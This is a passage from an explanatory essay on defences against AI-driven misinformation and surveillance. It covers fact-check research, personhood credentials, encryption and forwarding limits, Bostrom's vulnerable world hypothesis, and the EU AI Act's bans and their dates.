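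Among Americans, fact-checks that named the person or outlet behind a false claim lowered belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered both by about the same amount, which does more harm than good when most of what people read is true. A week later, all the effects on the Americans had disappeared.

Other warnings have not reduced belief in true claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught some of their 749 American participants about the persuasion tactics most common in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. One group was also reminded that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. In every group, taught or not, average belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. But on average, the lesson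 with the reminder did not clearly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. It helped only with claims on unfamiliar topics.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about flaws in AI-made pictures helped people spot fakes without making them more suspicious of real pictures. It contrasts this with an experiment in which repeated training led people to call more images fake. Reassurance alone may not prevent such suspicion. In a study of 1,105 Americans, *Striking the balance between fake and real* tested warnings that also mentioned how much honest information there is. The warnings did not improve people's judgement overall, and in some conditions people still trusted accurate information less. Short, specific advice looks safest, but its benefits are modest.

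### Proving who is real

Labels and fact-checks would not stop a swarm of fake accounts posing as neighbours, because each post may be harmless and true. The simplest defence is to require an identity document to open an account, but this lets the website, or a government that demands its records, trace every post to its author. In 2024, China's police and internet regulator proposed a national system linking online activity to legal identities. The system started in July 2025 and is officially voluntary.

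Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, suggest a check that reveals only that a user is a person:

1. Someone proves offline that they exist, for example by visiting a government office with a document.
2. The office, or another issuer, gives them one digital credential and no more.
3. When they join a website, their phone sends a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one.
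4. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the same person tries to open a second account, the website sees the same pseudonym and can refuse.

Another website would see a different pseudonym, and the two sites could not link the pseudonyms even with the issuer's help. The operator who ran 40 of the 300 accounts in a local group would need 40 people's credentials.

Operators might still get credentials by stealing them or by paying people who need the money. A credential also can't show who wrote a post, so its holder could keep publishing AI-written propaganda. Although it hides the holder's name, AI might still identify them by matching their writing style to something they had signed.

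Adler and colleagues also worry about people who cannot get a credential, people who keep quiet because they doubt the promise of privacy, and the power of issuers. If the government were the only issuer, it could refuse credentials to its opponents and shut them out of every website that required one. Having several issuers would make this harder but weaken the defence against swarms. If five issuers each gave everyone a credential, eight people could run those 40 accounts. Adler and colleagues therefore want both a choice of issuers and a limit on the total number of credentials.

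AI agents raise the same conflict. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, says that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and identify the person it is acting for. This would help someone bargaining with a company's agent. But a worker might want to use an agent to ask a regulator anonymously whether her employer's waste dumping is legal. Applied strictly, the rule would require the agent to identify her.

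### Encryption, targeting and lies

Encryption is one of the best protections against AI surveillance, because a government can't have AI read messages it can't decrypt. But encryption also makes false messages harder to catch. WhatsApp could not check the messages that carried the Indian kidnapping video, because it could not read them. A government could require phones to scan messages before encrypting them, but it could then use the same scanner to find plans to protest.

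WhatsApp slowed rumours without reading anyone's messages by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times, and later reported that the number of these messages had fallen by 70%. The limit would also slow a genuine flood warning, but it doesn't require anyone to decide which messages are true.

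Limits on targeting usually help with both manipulation and surveillance, since a company that can't use data about people's politics has less reason to collect it. The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, ban profiling people with sensitive data, such as their political opinions or ethnic origin, for online political adverts. Targeting with other personal data requires explicit consent. Google and Meta responded by withdrawing political adverts from the EU. Their withdrawal protects voters' data but deprives small parties of a cheap way to reach people.

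Rules against false content carry the greatest risk of abuse, because somebody has to decide what is false. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The law was nominally a remedy for misinformation, but it let the government jail people for describing the war accurately.

### Could some dangers justify watching everyone?

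Mass surveillance is a danger in the scenarios above, but in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considers whether it might one day be the only way for civilisation to survive.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that they would be. If physics had allowed anyone to build an atomic bomb from common materials, cities might not have lasted long.

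Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent rare crimes, no world authority can make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon capable of such devastation.

A rough calculation shows why ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose that each year one person in a billion would destroy a city with a homemade bomb if nobody stopped them. With eight billion people, that is eight cities a year, or 800 a century. To lose no more than one city a century, the authorities would have to stop 799 of those attacks. If 1% of the world's people lived in countries that refused to take part, about eight attacks a century would come from those countries alone.

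Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this now, and warns that the capacity for "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be a risk.

That risk is the main objection, because a system built to prevent one existential catastrophe might create another. If it could stop every bomb-maker, it could also be used to stop every dissident. It would have to work everywhere, which would remove the rival countries that Caplan considered the best protection against permanent totalitarianism.

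Critics can also say that watching citizens does not restrain the governments that watch them, and governments built all existing nuclear weapons. Bostrom's answer is stronger global governance, but that would give even more power to whoever runs it.

Narrower controls might work for many real technologies. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus without monitoring anyone's home. Such controls would fail against a weapon made from common materials, but nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. The argument shows only that total surveillance could be justified in some possible world, which may not be ours. A ruler who wanted the surveillance anyway would have reason to exaggerate the danger. People would need trustworthy information to judge the ruler's claim, and they would not have it in a society that had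 lost shared truth.

### What the EU has banned

The EU's AI Act deals with all three scenarios, mostly through narrow rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the dates, and these now apply:

| Subject | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
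| Social scoring | Bans scores that lead to unjustified bad treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated area of life | 2 February 2025 |
| Face databases | Bans building them by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras | 2 February 2025 |
| Live biometric identification | Bans police use in public places, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbots and deepfakes | Requires notice that a user is dealing with AI, and labels on deepfakes and some AI-made text | 2 August 2026 |
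| Hidden marks | Requires AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk biometric systems | Sets safety and oversight requirements for systems that the Act permits | 2 December 2027 |

Under exceptions to the ban, police can use live facial recognition to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The ban covers only live identification, so it doesn't apply when police film a protest and identify the marchers the next day. The high-risk rules for such systems don't take effect for another year.

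The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulation can cover even techniques people know about but can't resist. But a regulator would find the ban hard to use against a chatbot that shifted its users' views by one point, because the regulator would have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

The labelling rules leave out many of the people who cause information collapse. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media in a purely personal capacity. The AI company still has to put a hidden mark in the file, but most viewers would never see it. AI-made text on public matters needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it or an editor has control over it. This rule spares newspapers the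 loss of trust that labels can cause, but it would not have exposed the invented reporters whose stories some real news outlets published.

The largest gap is in surveillance. The Act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that wanted to watch its critics could call them a threat to national security.
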